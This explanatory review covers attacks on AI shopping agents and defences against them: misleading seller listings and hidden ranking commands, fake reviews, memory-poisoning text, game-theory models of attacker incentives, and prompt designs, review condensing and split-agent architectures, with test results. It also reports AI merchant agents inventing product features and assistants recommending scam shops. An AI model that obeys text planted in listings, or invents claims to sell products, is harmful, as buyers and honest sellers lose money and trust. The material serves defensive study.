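The researchers then estimated the effect of accurate inspections by going back over the completed trades and assuming that an inspection would reveal any missing item or overstated condition and that the buyer would then refuse. The table shows a seller agent's simulated weekly earnings, averaged over five models and three markets.

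| Inspection | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| As it worked in the simulation | $20 | $33 |
| Accurate, and buyers refuse bad items | $17.65 | $18.18 |

Accurate inspection would have removed nearly all the extra money sellers made by being dishonest. The researchers did not rerun the market, so the estimate leaves out how sellers would have adapted. Online shoppers can also rarely inspect a product before they pay. A marketplace would have to measure the backpack's laptop compartment itself, or rely on buyers to send bags back.

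### A penalty based on complaints

A platform that can't check a claim can still learn from complaints, though these are unreliable because many misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for this situation and tested it in a simulated market with AI merchants. Even when instructed to be honest, these merchants invented 63% to 80% of the product features they added under competition.

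After each round, the platform lowers a seller's reputation by this amount:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, and τ is the rate the platform tolerates. The seller's current reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1. The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ sets how much harsher it is for trusted sellers. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complain less about each lie.

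In the main setting, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the limit τ is 7.5%. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate is therefore not penalized, while a seller with a 20% rate is penalized for the 12.5 points above the limit. With λ at 3.6, a seller with the highest reputation receives a penalty 4.6 times as large as a seller with the lowest reputation and the same complaint rate.

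The tolerated rate protects honest sellers. They kept 100% of their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty that counted every complaint.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers also gave them a short note after a drop in reputation, with an instruction to reconsider behaviour that might have lost them sales. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of invented features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A marketplace can't add such a note to a seller's own AI system, and a dishonest seller has no reason to. The penalty still reduces a liar's sales by lowering its reputation. But Yang and colleagues gave the merchants the note in every comparison of buyers' welfare, so those results don't show how well the penalty works by itself.

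A careful liar can also stay just below the limit. Suppose 30% of misled buyers complain, and f is the share of buyers whom the seller misleads. The seller avoids any penalty as long as

0.30 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f) ≤ 0.075

which allows f to reach 10%. A strategy like this was hard for the AI merchants to follow. When the researchers told them to stay just under the limit, they invented too much and lost their reputation.

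Complaints also depend on what the buyer can notice. A buyer whose 16-inch laptop doesn't fit in the bag will probably complain. If a hidden command made the agent choose an adequate bag over a better one, the buyer has no reason to suspect it. Penalties based on complaints can punish false claims about the product, but they would miss much of the harm from steering the agent's comparison.

The survival chance in the formula, s, is still unknown for any large marketplace. Yu and colleagues used saved search results, and the other two studies used simulated markets. None of the three studies ran the same attack with and without a real platform's controls. The live tests by Nestaas and colleagues and by Zendel and colleagues used pages the researchers published themselves, so no marketplace checked the content first.

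### Whether limiting success deters sellers

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) uses game theory to study when sellers would choose not to attack. Hu concludes that reducing the success rate of attacks may barely change a seller's incentive to attack.

In the basic model, two sellers of identical products compete over many rounds. Each round has a total demand of 1, and each seller either attacks or holds back. An attack costs c and wins the whole market with probability p. If both sellers attack successfully, the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value, because users trust the recommendations less. Nestaas and colleagues saw a similar loss when several sellers used commands at once. A seller's expected profit in one round is:

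| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | 1/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Seller attacks | (1 + p)/2 − c | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c |

If either seller attacks, both attack in every later round. A seller who is thinking of attacking therefore has to weigh one good round against a worse future. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Over all rounds, attacking instead of holding back changes the seller's profit by:

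G(p) = [(1 − δ)p − δ(1 − β)p² − 2c] / [2(1 − δ)]

The first term is the immediate gain and the second is the damage once both sellers attack. Because the damage grows with the square of p, a stronger attack is eventually worse for the attacker. If each attack has a fixed cost, the gain is highest at

p* = (1 − δ) / [2δ(1 − β)]

Suppose δ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and c = 0.02. The best success rate for the attacker is then 56%. The platform now caps the success rate, and the attacker chooses the best rate still available:

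| Cap on success | Attacker's choice | Gain, as a share of one round's market |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 56% | 8.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 6.0% |
| 10% | Hold back | 0 |

Lowering the cap from 90% to 60% has no effect because the attacker's preferred level, p*, is 56%. Hu calls this the futile defence region. A cap of 30% does reduce the attacker's gain, and at a cap of about 11%, attacking is no longer profitable. Even in the model, then, a cap is futile only if it is above p* and attacking at p* is profitable.

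The region also depends on how patient the sellers are. If δ is 0.4 and the other numbers stay the same, the formula puts p* above 100%. The attacker then wants the strongest possible attack, so every cap reduces its gain. If δ is 0.9, retaliation would cost the attacker so much that attacking is never profitable, with or without a cap.

The assumption about retaliation is harder to defend. In the model, each seller sees after every round whether the other attacked. A real backpack seller sees only that its sales through agents have fallen, and the cause could be a rival's trick, a better product or a model update. Hu acknowledges this and argues, correctly, that perfect observation is the most favourable case for cooperation. But the futile region in this example exists only because the attacker fears retaliation. If rivals never respond, the attacker gains p/2 − c in every round, and each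 reduction in its success rate costs it money.

Hu's conclusion about cheap attacks is more convincing. A weak attack that costs almost nothing can remain profitable even when the platform has pushed the success rate close to zero. Hu therefore recommends both lowering success rates and raising attackers' costs, including by penalizing failed attempts.

The backpack example illustrates how these measures combine. Without a filter, a seller with a 1% chance of getting caught would have to lose $400,000 if caught for the attempt to stop being profitable. If a filter removes 90% of misleading text, the expected gain falls to $400, and a loss of $40,000 is enough.

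## Defences built into the agent

When a misleading listing gets past the platform, the agent's developer can still limit its effect. The easiest way is to change the agent's instructions, which takes a few sentences and no new software. *SafeGEO* tested five such changes against its eight realistic documents. It tested each one on the same 14,400 attacked cases, with the same candidates and the same sources in the same order.

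One case shows how the changes differ. A small software company wants a tool that transcribes meetings. It requires single sign-on (SSO), which lets employees log in with their company account, on the cheapest paid plan. CanopyMeet Pilot doesn't offer SSO on that plan, but the seller claims on its page that it does. A pricing table among the other sources contradicts this claim.

- Defensive prompting tells the agent to treat sources as evidence, not instructions, and to leave a claim uncertain unless the sources clearly support it. The agent should therefore not assume that the cheapest plan includes SSO.
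- Rationale elicitation requires a short reason and a cited source line for each top recommendation. The agent has to justify choosing CanopyMeet Pilot, but it can cite the seller's page.
- Context balancing requires the agent to compare important claims across all the sources, so that one promotional page doesn't dominate. The agent has to consider the pricing table as well.
- Instruction filtering tells the agent to disregard lines about how AI systems should rank a product, but to keep using facts from the same page. The agent may still believe the SSO claim.
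- Evidence breakdown makes the agent write down a check of each candidate's important claims before it ranks anything.

The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three.

| Change to the instructions | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% | 72.6% |
| Defensive prompting | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% | 68.2% |
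| Rationale elicitation | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 72.5% |
| Context balancing | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 62.9% |
| Instruction filtering | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| Evidence breakdown | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| None, with truthful text instead of an attack | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4.6% |

Evidence breakdown worked best with every model. It cut top-three placement by up to 39.2 percentage points, while defensive prompting cut it by at most 15.1 points. But even with evidence breakdown, the agent's first choice broke a firm requirement in 42% to 79% of cases, compared with 17% to 41% when the text was truthful.

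Asking the models for reasons did not reliably help. It made Qwen and Devstral slightly more likely to promote the flawed product. Gemma promoted that product less often, but its rankings got worse overall, and the share of cases in which one of the best products ranked in the top three fell from 67.9% to 50.0%.

Instruction filtering had little effect, probably because the models were already told in the standard request to ignore instructions inside sources. Most of the attacks also relied on misleading evidence, which the filter does not remove.

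### A false claim in the evidence check

With evidence breakdown, the agent should handle the SSO claim like this:

1. It reads the request and notes that the choice depends on SSO being part of the cheapest plan.
2. It looks for every source line about CanopyMeet Pilot and SSO. The seller's page supports the claim and the pricing table contradicts it.
3. It chooses one of four labels: supported, conflicting or refuted, unverified or missing, or needs verification. Here it should choose "conflicting or refuted" and cite the pricing table.
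4. It does the same for the other requirements and candidates, and then ranks the products using these notes.

The agent fills in the labels itself, from the same sources that contain the seller's text, so it can still miss the contradiction. Gemma cited the contradicting evidence 40.2% of the time with the check and 12.6% without it. If no other source mentions SSO, the agent should label the claim unverified, but it may instead accept the seller's page as support.

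The check also works less well when the seller omits a drawback than when the seller makes a false claim. With Gemma, it cut top-three placement from 75.4% to 40.2% for a checklist containing a false claim, but only from 84.0% to 63.4% for a comparison note that omitted the drawback. When the drawback is omitted, the agent has no claim to test, so it has to notice the gap or find the drawback elsewhere.

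An agent's ability to detect a false claim depends on how much it reads. In a separate test of DeepSeek with no mitigation, cutting the number of sources to five raised how often the flawed product appeared in the top three from 72.6% to 99.3%. An operator that has its agent open fewer pages to save money may therefore remove the evidence that would expose a false claim.

### Counting each review claim once

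Reviews can also influence an agent through repetition. For *ANTIDOTE* (November 2026), Hou, Geng and colleagues collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products on the Chinese marketplaces JD and Taobao. In the reviews they analysed closely, only about 20% of the text described a concrete attribute such as comfort or noise. Much of the rest was general praise, which makes fake praise easy to hide. As they added a sentence of empty praise to more of the lowest-ranked product's reviews, the product kept rising in the ranking.

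Their defence, called Sieve, condenses the reviews before the agent ranks the products:

1. A language model extracts each claim about a concrete aspect of the product and marks it as positive or negative. It discards general praise.
2. It gives claims with the same meaning the same label, so "the zip feels solid" and "sturdy zips" become one entry.
3. For each label, it records a 1 if any review makes a positive claim and a separate 1 if any review makes a negative one. Otherwise it records a 0.

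If 40 reviews praise a backpack's zips and one reports a broken zip, Sieve records a 1 for praise and a 1 for complaints. Another hundred fake reviews praising the zips would not change either number.

The lowest-ranked product on a list of about 50 rose only 2 places when all of its reviews contained empty praise. Without the merging step, it rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. Praise written by an attacker who knew how Sieve works raised the product 5 and 7 places, respectively.

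Invented claims about real attributes were harder to stop. The table shows how many places the product gained with GPT-5.5, by the share of its reviews that contained such a claim.

| Defence | 20% of reviews | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| Warning in the prompt | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Detector from Yu and colleagues | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Defence adapted from *SafeGEO* | 10 | 21 | 30 |
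| Sieve | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Sieve doesn't check facts, so the first copy of a false claim still counts. At 20% it did no better than the defence from *SafeGEO*. Sieve's advantage comes from giving no extra weight to later copies.

But the number of reviews that agree is also useful. A shopper would reasonably treat one broken zip among 41 reviews as bad luck, while Sieve gives that complaint the same weight as all the praise. A seller could exploit this by posting one fake complaint about a rival. Hou and colleagues tested only attempts to promote a product, so their results don't show how Sieve would handle the invented safety hazards in Zendel and colleagues' fake reviews.

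*ANTIDOTE* also includes a search module called Forage, which runs four extra searches for products with features that are rare in the first results. This gives the agent a wider range of products to choose from but does not make the sources more trustworthy. Using both modules didn't reduce ordinary recommendation quality in a test on Taobao, where the share of GPT-5.5's recommendations that an AI judge considered a good match rose from 56.0% to 58.2%.

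### Keeping the seller's text away from the decision

A developer can also split the agent so that the part that makes the decision never reads the seller's text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

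One of their case studies is a product recommender that summarises reviews from an online store. If a single model reads all the reviews together, a command in one of them can change what the model writes about every product. The safer design, called map-reduce, has two stages:

1. In the map stage, a separate model reads each review on its own and fills in fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use".
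2. In the reduce stage, the system combines these entries and recommends the products that do best. Ordinary software can do this without a language model.

A command to recommend another product fits none of the categories. It can still corrupt the entry for its own review, but it can't affect other reviews or products.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a dual-LLM design for a booking assistant. In their example, the user wants a simple room, but a hotel's description contains an instruction to book an expensive suite. One model turns the user's request into a plan and never reads the description. A second model, which has no tools, reads the description and rates the hotel. The instruction can't add a step to the plan, though it may still lead the second model to give the hotel a high rating.

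These designs stop commands better than false facts because the agent needs facts from the seller. Suppose a map-reduce agent reads the backpack listing and extracts a price of $139 and a false laptop size of 16 inches. If the listing also says "rank this bag first", the software drops the command because it has no field for it. But it keeps the false size because 16 inches is a valid value for the laptop field. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a malicious review can score well in every category, but point out that an attacker could achieve the same by writing a good review.

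The map-reduce design should also block a listing's claims about its rivals, because each listing can fill in only its own fields. However, these conclusions are based on how the systems work, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not measure success rates for the recommender. Fixed categories also lose information, since a shopper who has never bought a travel backpack may not think to include hip belt stiffness, although the agent can suggest categories first.

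### Verified fields and shuffled lists

Comparing offers on structured fields protects the user only if someone other than the seller has verified those fields. The format alone does not help. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that a sales claim about 10,000 customers influenced the model Jev more when the product cards were passed as a structured object that still contained the claim. The claim's price-equivalent rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

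Yu and colleagues propose adding a second reader that checks a listing's claims against the request and the catalogue, but they have not built one. Showing the agent the relevant figure is not always enough to protect it. In Louck and colleagues' tests, false claims about a rival rarely changed choices based on star ratings but often changed those based on release dates.

Shuffling the offers addresses the advantage of being listed first. With GPT-4o, an expert recommendation had a price-equivalent of 25.7% when the recommended product came first and 13.1% when it came second. For a low-stock notice, the figures were 6.1% and 0.9%. A single shuffle only gives this advantage to a random seller. To cancel it, the agent has to compare the offers in several orders and combine the answers, which at least doubles the number of model calls.

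Even when an agent shuffles the offers and combines its answers, the expert recommendation keeps its price-equivalent of 19.8%. Shuffling reduces the influence of whoever orders the list but leaves most of the seller's. It also doesn't help an agent that always picks the first offer, because its combined answers would tie.

### Checking sources and asking the user

An agent can require support for a listing's claims from a source that the seller doesn't control. Context balancing, a mild version of this, lowered top-three placement by 3 to 12 points. A stricter agent could reject any claim it can't confirm, but it would also reject many genuine new ingredients, which models are poor at distinguishing from invented ones.

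Citations let the user check the agent's work but give the user more to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that citations can show why a product meets a criterion but may not show why the agent passed over the others. An attack that discredits a rival could therefore go unnoticed.

The agent can also ask the user to confirm before it buys. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for sensitive actions but warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. When asking about a backpack, for example, the agent could make its request more useful by telling the user that only the seller claims it fits a 16-inch laptop.

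If an agent asks the user about every purchase, the user gains little from delegating. The agent could instead ask only about offers with warning signs. *Preference Is Not Permission* tests one such offer, an unexplained discount from a seller with no ratings.

### Time, money and lost information

Hou and colleagues measured what their defence costs per recommendation with GPT-5.5 on Taobao:

| Setup | Searches | Model calls | Tokens | Time |
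|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 1 | 87,000 | 20 seconds |
| Sieve | 1 | 2 | 150,000 | 23 seconds |
| Forage | 5 | 5 | 134,000 | 32 seconds |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 197,000 | 34 seconds |

At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the cost would rise from about 17 cents to 39 cents. That is negligible for a hotel booking but could exceed the operator's income from a pack of paper towels. Sieve's summaries don't depend on the user's request, so an operator could prepare them once and reuse them.

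Evidence breakdown makes the agent write notes on about 20 candidates before it answers, which takes time and tokens. Under attack, this defence raised the share of cases with one of the best products in the top three from 60.8% to 69.7% with Qwen, but lowered it from 57.7% to 51.4% with DeepSeek. *SafeGEO* tested the mitigations only on attacked cases, so it doesn't show whether they would make shortlists worse when every seller is honest. It also tested them one at a time, and a combination might work better.

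### Developers' own test results

Developers also train models to resist commands in web pages, and recent results are much better than those from early 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement in its agent safety tests was on prompt injection, including when the model uses a browser. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

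OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct attacks through the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6, but that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as a seller's would.

Repeated attempts matter because a seller can keep rewriting its listing. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5's result of no successes in 129 scenarios is a large improvement, although it is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

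These tests count only cases where an agent follows an attacker's instructions, so they would miss an agent buying a laptop because its listing gave a false size.

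## Harm to buyers and honest sellers

If a listing gives a false laptop size and an agent buys the wrong backpack as a result, the buyer loses money even though the agent followed no hidden command. Other misleading listings make the buyer overpay for a bag that fits, or pay a shop that never ships one. Honest sellers also lose sales. Some of these harms have reached real customers, while the evidence for others comes only from experiments.

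| Harm | Best evidence so far | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Paying more | Laboratory | Misleading content moves agents to more expensive offers |
| Unsuitable product | Laboratory | Agents' first choices break firm requirements more often |
| Unsafe product | Test on a live product | An assistant recommended a cot that did badly in a safety test, with no known manipulation |
| Money lost to a fake shop | Documented cases | Cloned shops took payment and got visitors through AI recommendations |
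| Lost sales for honest sellers | Laboratory and surveys | Attacks divert or cancel orders, and shoppers drop products that an assistant criticises |

### Attacks with more than one victim

StakeBench, the set of tests in *Who Pays the Price?* (June 2026), sorts attacks by the party they harm. Wang and colleagues defined four harmful outcomes for each of three parties:

- **Users:** leaked order or payment data, leaked personal information, unwanted purchases and tampered orders.
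- **Sellers:** biased reviews, manipulated ratings, malicious cancellations and inflated orders.
- **The platform:** instructions that pretend to come from an authority, unauthorised actions, skipped steps and endless loops.

The attacker can write only product reviews, their ratings and the information sellers supply, so some of the attacks need more than a listing.

Wang and colleagues tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in a working mock shop where the agents could search, place orders and manage them. They ran each agent on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted 22 attack templates to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases and 3,168 runs. Thirteen of the templates placed the attack in the shop's content. Those attacks succeeded in 41.67% of runs (195 of 468) with the most resistant combination of agent and model, and in 68.59% (321 of 468) with the least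 resistant. No combination reliably resisted any of the harmful outcomes.

Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded most often. Attacks aimed at users succeeded in about half of the runs and mostly left the user's own task intact. The researchers give each possible result a name:

| | User's task completed | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds** | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |
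| **Attack fails** | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a backpack, and text in a listing makes the agent reveal the shopper's address. If the agent still buys a suitable backpack, the result is stealthy parasitism, and the shopper has no reason to look for a leak. If it doesn't buy one, the result is compounded failure, and the shopper will at least notice that something went wrong.

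Under the researchers' labelling, every attack on a user or seller through the shop's content also counts as harming the platform, so this overlap is closer to a definition than a finding. An agent that leaks an address, for example, also breaks the platform's limits on what it may do.

StakeBench's success rates can't be converted into money, because a leaked address and an unwanted purchase each count as one success. Many of the attacks also don't try to influence product comparisons. StakeBench is therefore better evidence of who is exposed than of how much they lose.

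### Paying more

The evidence that seller-controlled content makes buyers overpay comes from simulated shopping. *AgentLAB* describes a shopping agent told by its user to favour low prices. During the session, an attacker adds lines to product descriptions and search results that promote another goal, such as preferring a certain brand. Each line looks harmless by itself, but together they can change what the agent is looking for, which Jiang and colleagues call objective drifting. An attacker can also cause this drift by claiming authority or redefining the task.

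A seller could copy only part of this attack, because sellers can't write in the search results or change their text during the session. Louck and colleagues tested a false claim that a cheaper item had been discontinued, which is closer to what a seller could publish. This claim usually moved the agent to the more expensive item.

The average loss depends on the price premium and how often the agent pays it. In the earlier price-equivalent example, the agent chose between a $100 product and a matched one with an added sentence. It picked the one with the sentence 56% of the time at $112 and 20% of the time at $118. Shoppers therefore overpay by an average of 0.56 × $12 = $6.72 at $112, but only 0.20 × $18 = $3.60 at $118. A smaller premium can thus do more total harm than a larger one. This calculation assumes that the sentence is worth nothing to the buyer, which is reasonable for an invented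 endorsement but not for a true one.

Agents can also overspend when nobody is manipulating them. Price differences between models in PriceBench are large, so the choice of agent may matter more to some travellers than anything a hotel writes in its listing.

### Unsuitable and unsafe products

Laboratory tests clearly show that misleading pages lead agents to unsuitable products. In *SafeGEO*, such pages made the agent's first choice violate a firm requirement far more often, although agents also made this mistake when the text was truthful.

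A test of live products also found many ordinary errors. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, put 220 shopping questions to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. Of these questions, 86% produced a factual conflict, often about prices or specifications, that reappeared when the question was repeated. Conflicting answers about the same offer can't all be right, but they don't show that a shopper would buy the wrong thing, and Product.ai has a commercial interest in the problem. If a buyer ends up with a laptop bag that is too small, it may be hard to tell whether the seller misled the agent or the agent made a mistake on its own.

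The evidence on unsafe products is more limited. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, by the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, describes a live test in which Meta AI recommended a portable cot that CHOICE considers potentially dangerous. CHOICE had found the mattress too soft, so a baby who rolled over could suffocate. The retailer, Kmart, disputes this and cites other laboratories' reports that its products pass safety tests. CHOICE tests cots against a voluntary standard that is stricter than the legal requirements.

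CHOICE objects to the cot itself, not to anything the seller wrote to influence the assistant. But an agent can't press on a mattress and has to rely on what others say about it, which a dishonest seller could exploit. Leaving out a drawback was among the most effective tactics in *SafeGEO*. The harm from an unsafe product can also exceed its purchase price, because a refund doesn't make up for an injury.

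Fake reviews could create a different safety problem by sending customers to an attacker's business, which might have no safety record. In tests by Zendel and colleagues, invented hazards steered agents away from established diving centres and other providers. The agents instead recommended a company that did not exist, so nobody could measure whether a customer would have been less safe.

### Money lost to fake shops

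The clearest real losses come from shops that take payment and deliver nothing. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported on 26 November that scammers use AI to copy real online stores, and that shopping agents often can't tell the difference. According to Focal News' retelling of the story, *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), Spokeo, a company that collects public data, had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands, including UGG, Converse and L.L. Bean. The count doesn't show whether an agent recommended any of these shops.

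The evidence about AI recommendations comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits. In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. It checked them for shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. A scammer can later take over an abandoned address, so that an old recommendation leads to a new fake shop. Antipov (2026) describes the study in more detail in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*.

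Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). The assistants therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers.

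In one answer, Perplexity described a fake Stüssy shop as the clothing brand's official site and said its products were guaranteed to be authentic. Questions about international delivery and regional shops were especially risky, and 16% of the answers to them included suspicious web addresses. Some assistants named regional shops for brands that have none.

Focal News gives a much higher figure, more than 18%, for answers that drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site. That figure may include a wider range of sites, but neither account explains the difference. The rate also fell quickly, from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Antipov notes that Podqi wrote the questions itself and that its results don't show how many people followed the links or lost money.

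A British warning comes closer to showing actual losses. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* reports, using data from the free scam-checking service Ask Silver, that recommendations from AI search tools sent hundreds of visitors a day to copies of real retailers' websites. These copies took payment for products that never arrived. Four of the five addresses listed imitated the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley. The warning doesn't give the number of visitors who paid.

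National Trading Standards blames poisoning, which means planting documents in the data used to train a model. It cites research showing that relatively few documents can create a hidden weakness in a model, but that research doesn't show that these shops used the method. A simpler explanation is that the assistants found the copies through an ordinary web search. If so, a better filter on search results would help more than cleaner training data.

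Squire's *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam* documents a fake retailer that got past both a publisher's advertising checks and AI shopping tools. Its advertisement in a popular news app said an elderly craftswoman was retiring and selling her knitwear at 70% off. The article appears on the website of F-Secure, which sells protection against such scams, but the case still shows that fake shops can find customers without AI.

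The operators of these shops have more freedom than marketplace sellers because they write every page themselves, can copy a trusted brand's name and never have to pass a marketplace's checks. An agent that buys only inside one marketplace would avoid most of these shops, although it could still encounter dishonest sellers there. Whether a victim can get the money back depends on the payment method and on who is legally responsible.

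*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) tested nine models on Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs, with the agents making the purchases themselves. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average.

The overall figure averages models that behave very differently, so a shopper can't use it to judge how risky a particular agent is. It also depends on which nine models Manic chose. The deal was obviously fake, so the result doesn't measure how often agents would fall for a careful copy of a real shop. It also doesn't measure how often real shoppers' agents come across such deals.

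### Lost sales for honest sellers

When an agent chooses one offer from a fixed set, any share of selections that a misleading listing gains comes from its rivals. In the earlier backpack example, if seven rivals split the 500 lost sales equally, each would lose about 71 sales, or about $571 at a profit of $8 a bag. A seller could easily mistake that for an ordinary dip in demand. If the listing instead made a false claim about one competitor, that competitor might bear most of the $4,000 total loss.

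Manipulating an agent may leave the buyer no worse off. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planted review that steers the agent to an acceptable product. Competing sellers still lose the sale, and the marketplace's rankings become less reliable. Tests that measure only whether the user's task succeeded would miss this harm.

Surveys suggest sellers can also lose customers because of an assistant's warnings when people make the final choice. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* cites a 2026 survey of US consumers who shop with AI. About half (50.9%) had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns, and 12.1% said this happened often. A similar share had at least sometimes switched from their usual brand because of an AI recommendation. These answers rely on people's memories, and many of the concerns may have been justified.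 But an invented safety hazard would harm an honest seller in the same way if the assistant repeated it.

Fake shops harm the brands they copy as well as the buyers. PPC Land reports on a survey of 1,029 US adults by BrandShield, which sells protection against online impersonation. Almost nobody blamed the real company for a scam in its name, but roughly three in ten said they would stop clicking on its advertisements. AI recommendations may harm small brands more, because risky links appeared about half as often in answers to Podqi's questions about well-known companies.

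Defences can also harm honest sellers, since a detector's false alarm can push their listings down the ranking. These sellers may also feel pressure to copy their rivals' tactics, as the sellers do in Hu's repeated-game model.

### How one listing can affect many buyers

One listing can influence every agent that reads it, whereas a salesperson has to persuade each customer separately. Many of those agents run on the same model and may respond to the text in the same way. A Futurism article describes how a BBC journalist published a single blog post falsely claiming that he was a champion hot dog eater, which led ChatGPT to repeat the claim to other users.

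The seller can also rehearse. Suppose 1,000 shoppers consider a product and each loses $50 if a misleading description works. Compare two cases:

1. People read the description themselves, and each has a separate 10% chance of falling for it. About 100 people do, and together they lose about $5,000, whichever description the seller publishes.
2. All 1,000 shoppers use the same model, and each possible description has a 10% chance of working on it. A description that works misleads every agent, and the total loss is $50,000. A description that fails causes no loss.

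If the seller publishes an untested description, the average loss is $5,000 in both cases. But in the second case, the seller can try 20 descriptions on the model first and publish one that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, which raises the average loss to about $44,000.

Real agents are less uniform than this. Users make different requests, the candidate listings change, and the same model can answer differently from one run to the next. Even when Caville and colleagues replayed their edits on the model they had tuned them on, the edits did not always work. A model update can also suddenly remove a seller's advantage. Shared models also help defenders, because one improvement can protect every user at once.

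An attack may also keep affecting an agent after it leaves the listing. Some agents remember their user's preferences between sessions. Jiang and colleagues illustrate how hidden text in the description of a USB drive could plant a false memory about the user's habits. When the agent later handles a file, it relies on this and similar memories and publishes private data. A false preference for a brand might affect later purchases in the same way, though this example doesn't test that.

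Buyers are unlikely to notice many of these losses. A buyer browsing a results page can see that a similar bag costs $20 less, but a buyer whose agent presents a single bag has no rejected offers to compare it with.

### Whether people would choose better

Some buyers may still do better with a manipulated agent than by shopping alone. Fortune (2025) describes how tedious it can be to search through millions of products, filters, reviews and advertisements, and cites early evidence from the traffic analysts Similarweb that people who arrived at a shop from ChatGPT were better informed and readier to buy than those who came from a typical Google search. In Wadi and Ma's comparison, agents also searched more widely than people. An agent that considers 20 bags might find a better one than a person who stops at three, even if misleading text sometimes affects its choice. However, Fortune concluded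 in November 2025 that, for the most part, bots had not yet meaningfully improved shopping.

People also fall for sales tactics and fake shops. CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Malwarebytes, in which 28% of consumers had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the previous year. Some had paid professional-looking shops that never sent their orders. Criminals had used AI to deceive people in these scams, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI agents are fooled, but it does show that having a person check the shop isn't a reliable defence.

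The experiment by Cherep and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing people with AI agents. Short sales messages influenced people more than they influenced about half of the models, but much less than they influenced the most sensitive ones. However, the experiment used ordinary sales copy and didn't test whether people could detect false specifications or cloned shops. People may be better than agents at noticing a strange web address, while agents may be better at comparing 20 specifications.

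Some models resisted particular attacks completely. Claude Opus never bought the fake deal in Manic's test, and GPT-5.5 resisted the false claim about a rival every time in Louck and colleagues' software test. However, Claude Opus 5 often fell for that false claim, so a model family's success against an obvious fraud is weak evidence that it will resist a subtler one.

### Losses in the real market

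Nobody knows how much money buyers lose when sellers mislead their agents, because fraud statistics rarely separate these cases from other scams. Which?'s *4 ways scammers exploit Black Friday* cites £11.8 million in UK losses to online shopping fraud between November 2024 and January 2025, with no separate figure for AI. If agents had made 1% of online purchases in that period and fallen for fraud as often as people, they would have accounted for about £118,000 of those losses. An amount that small could easily go unnoticed amid normal year-to-year variation.

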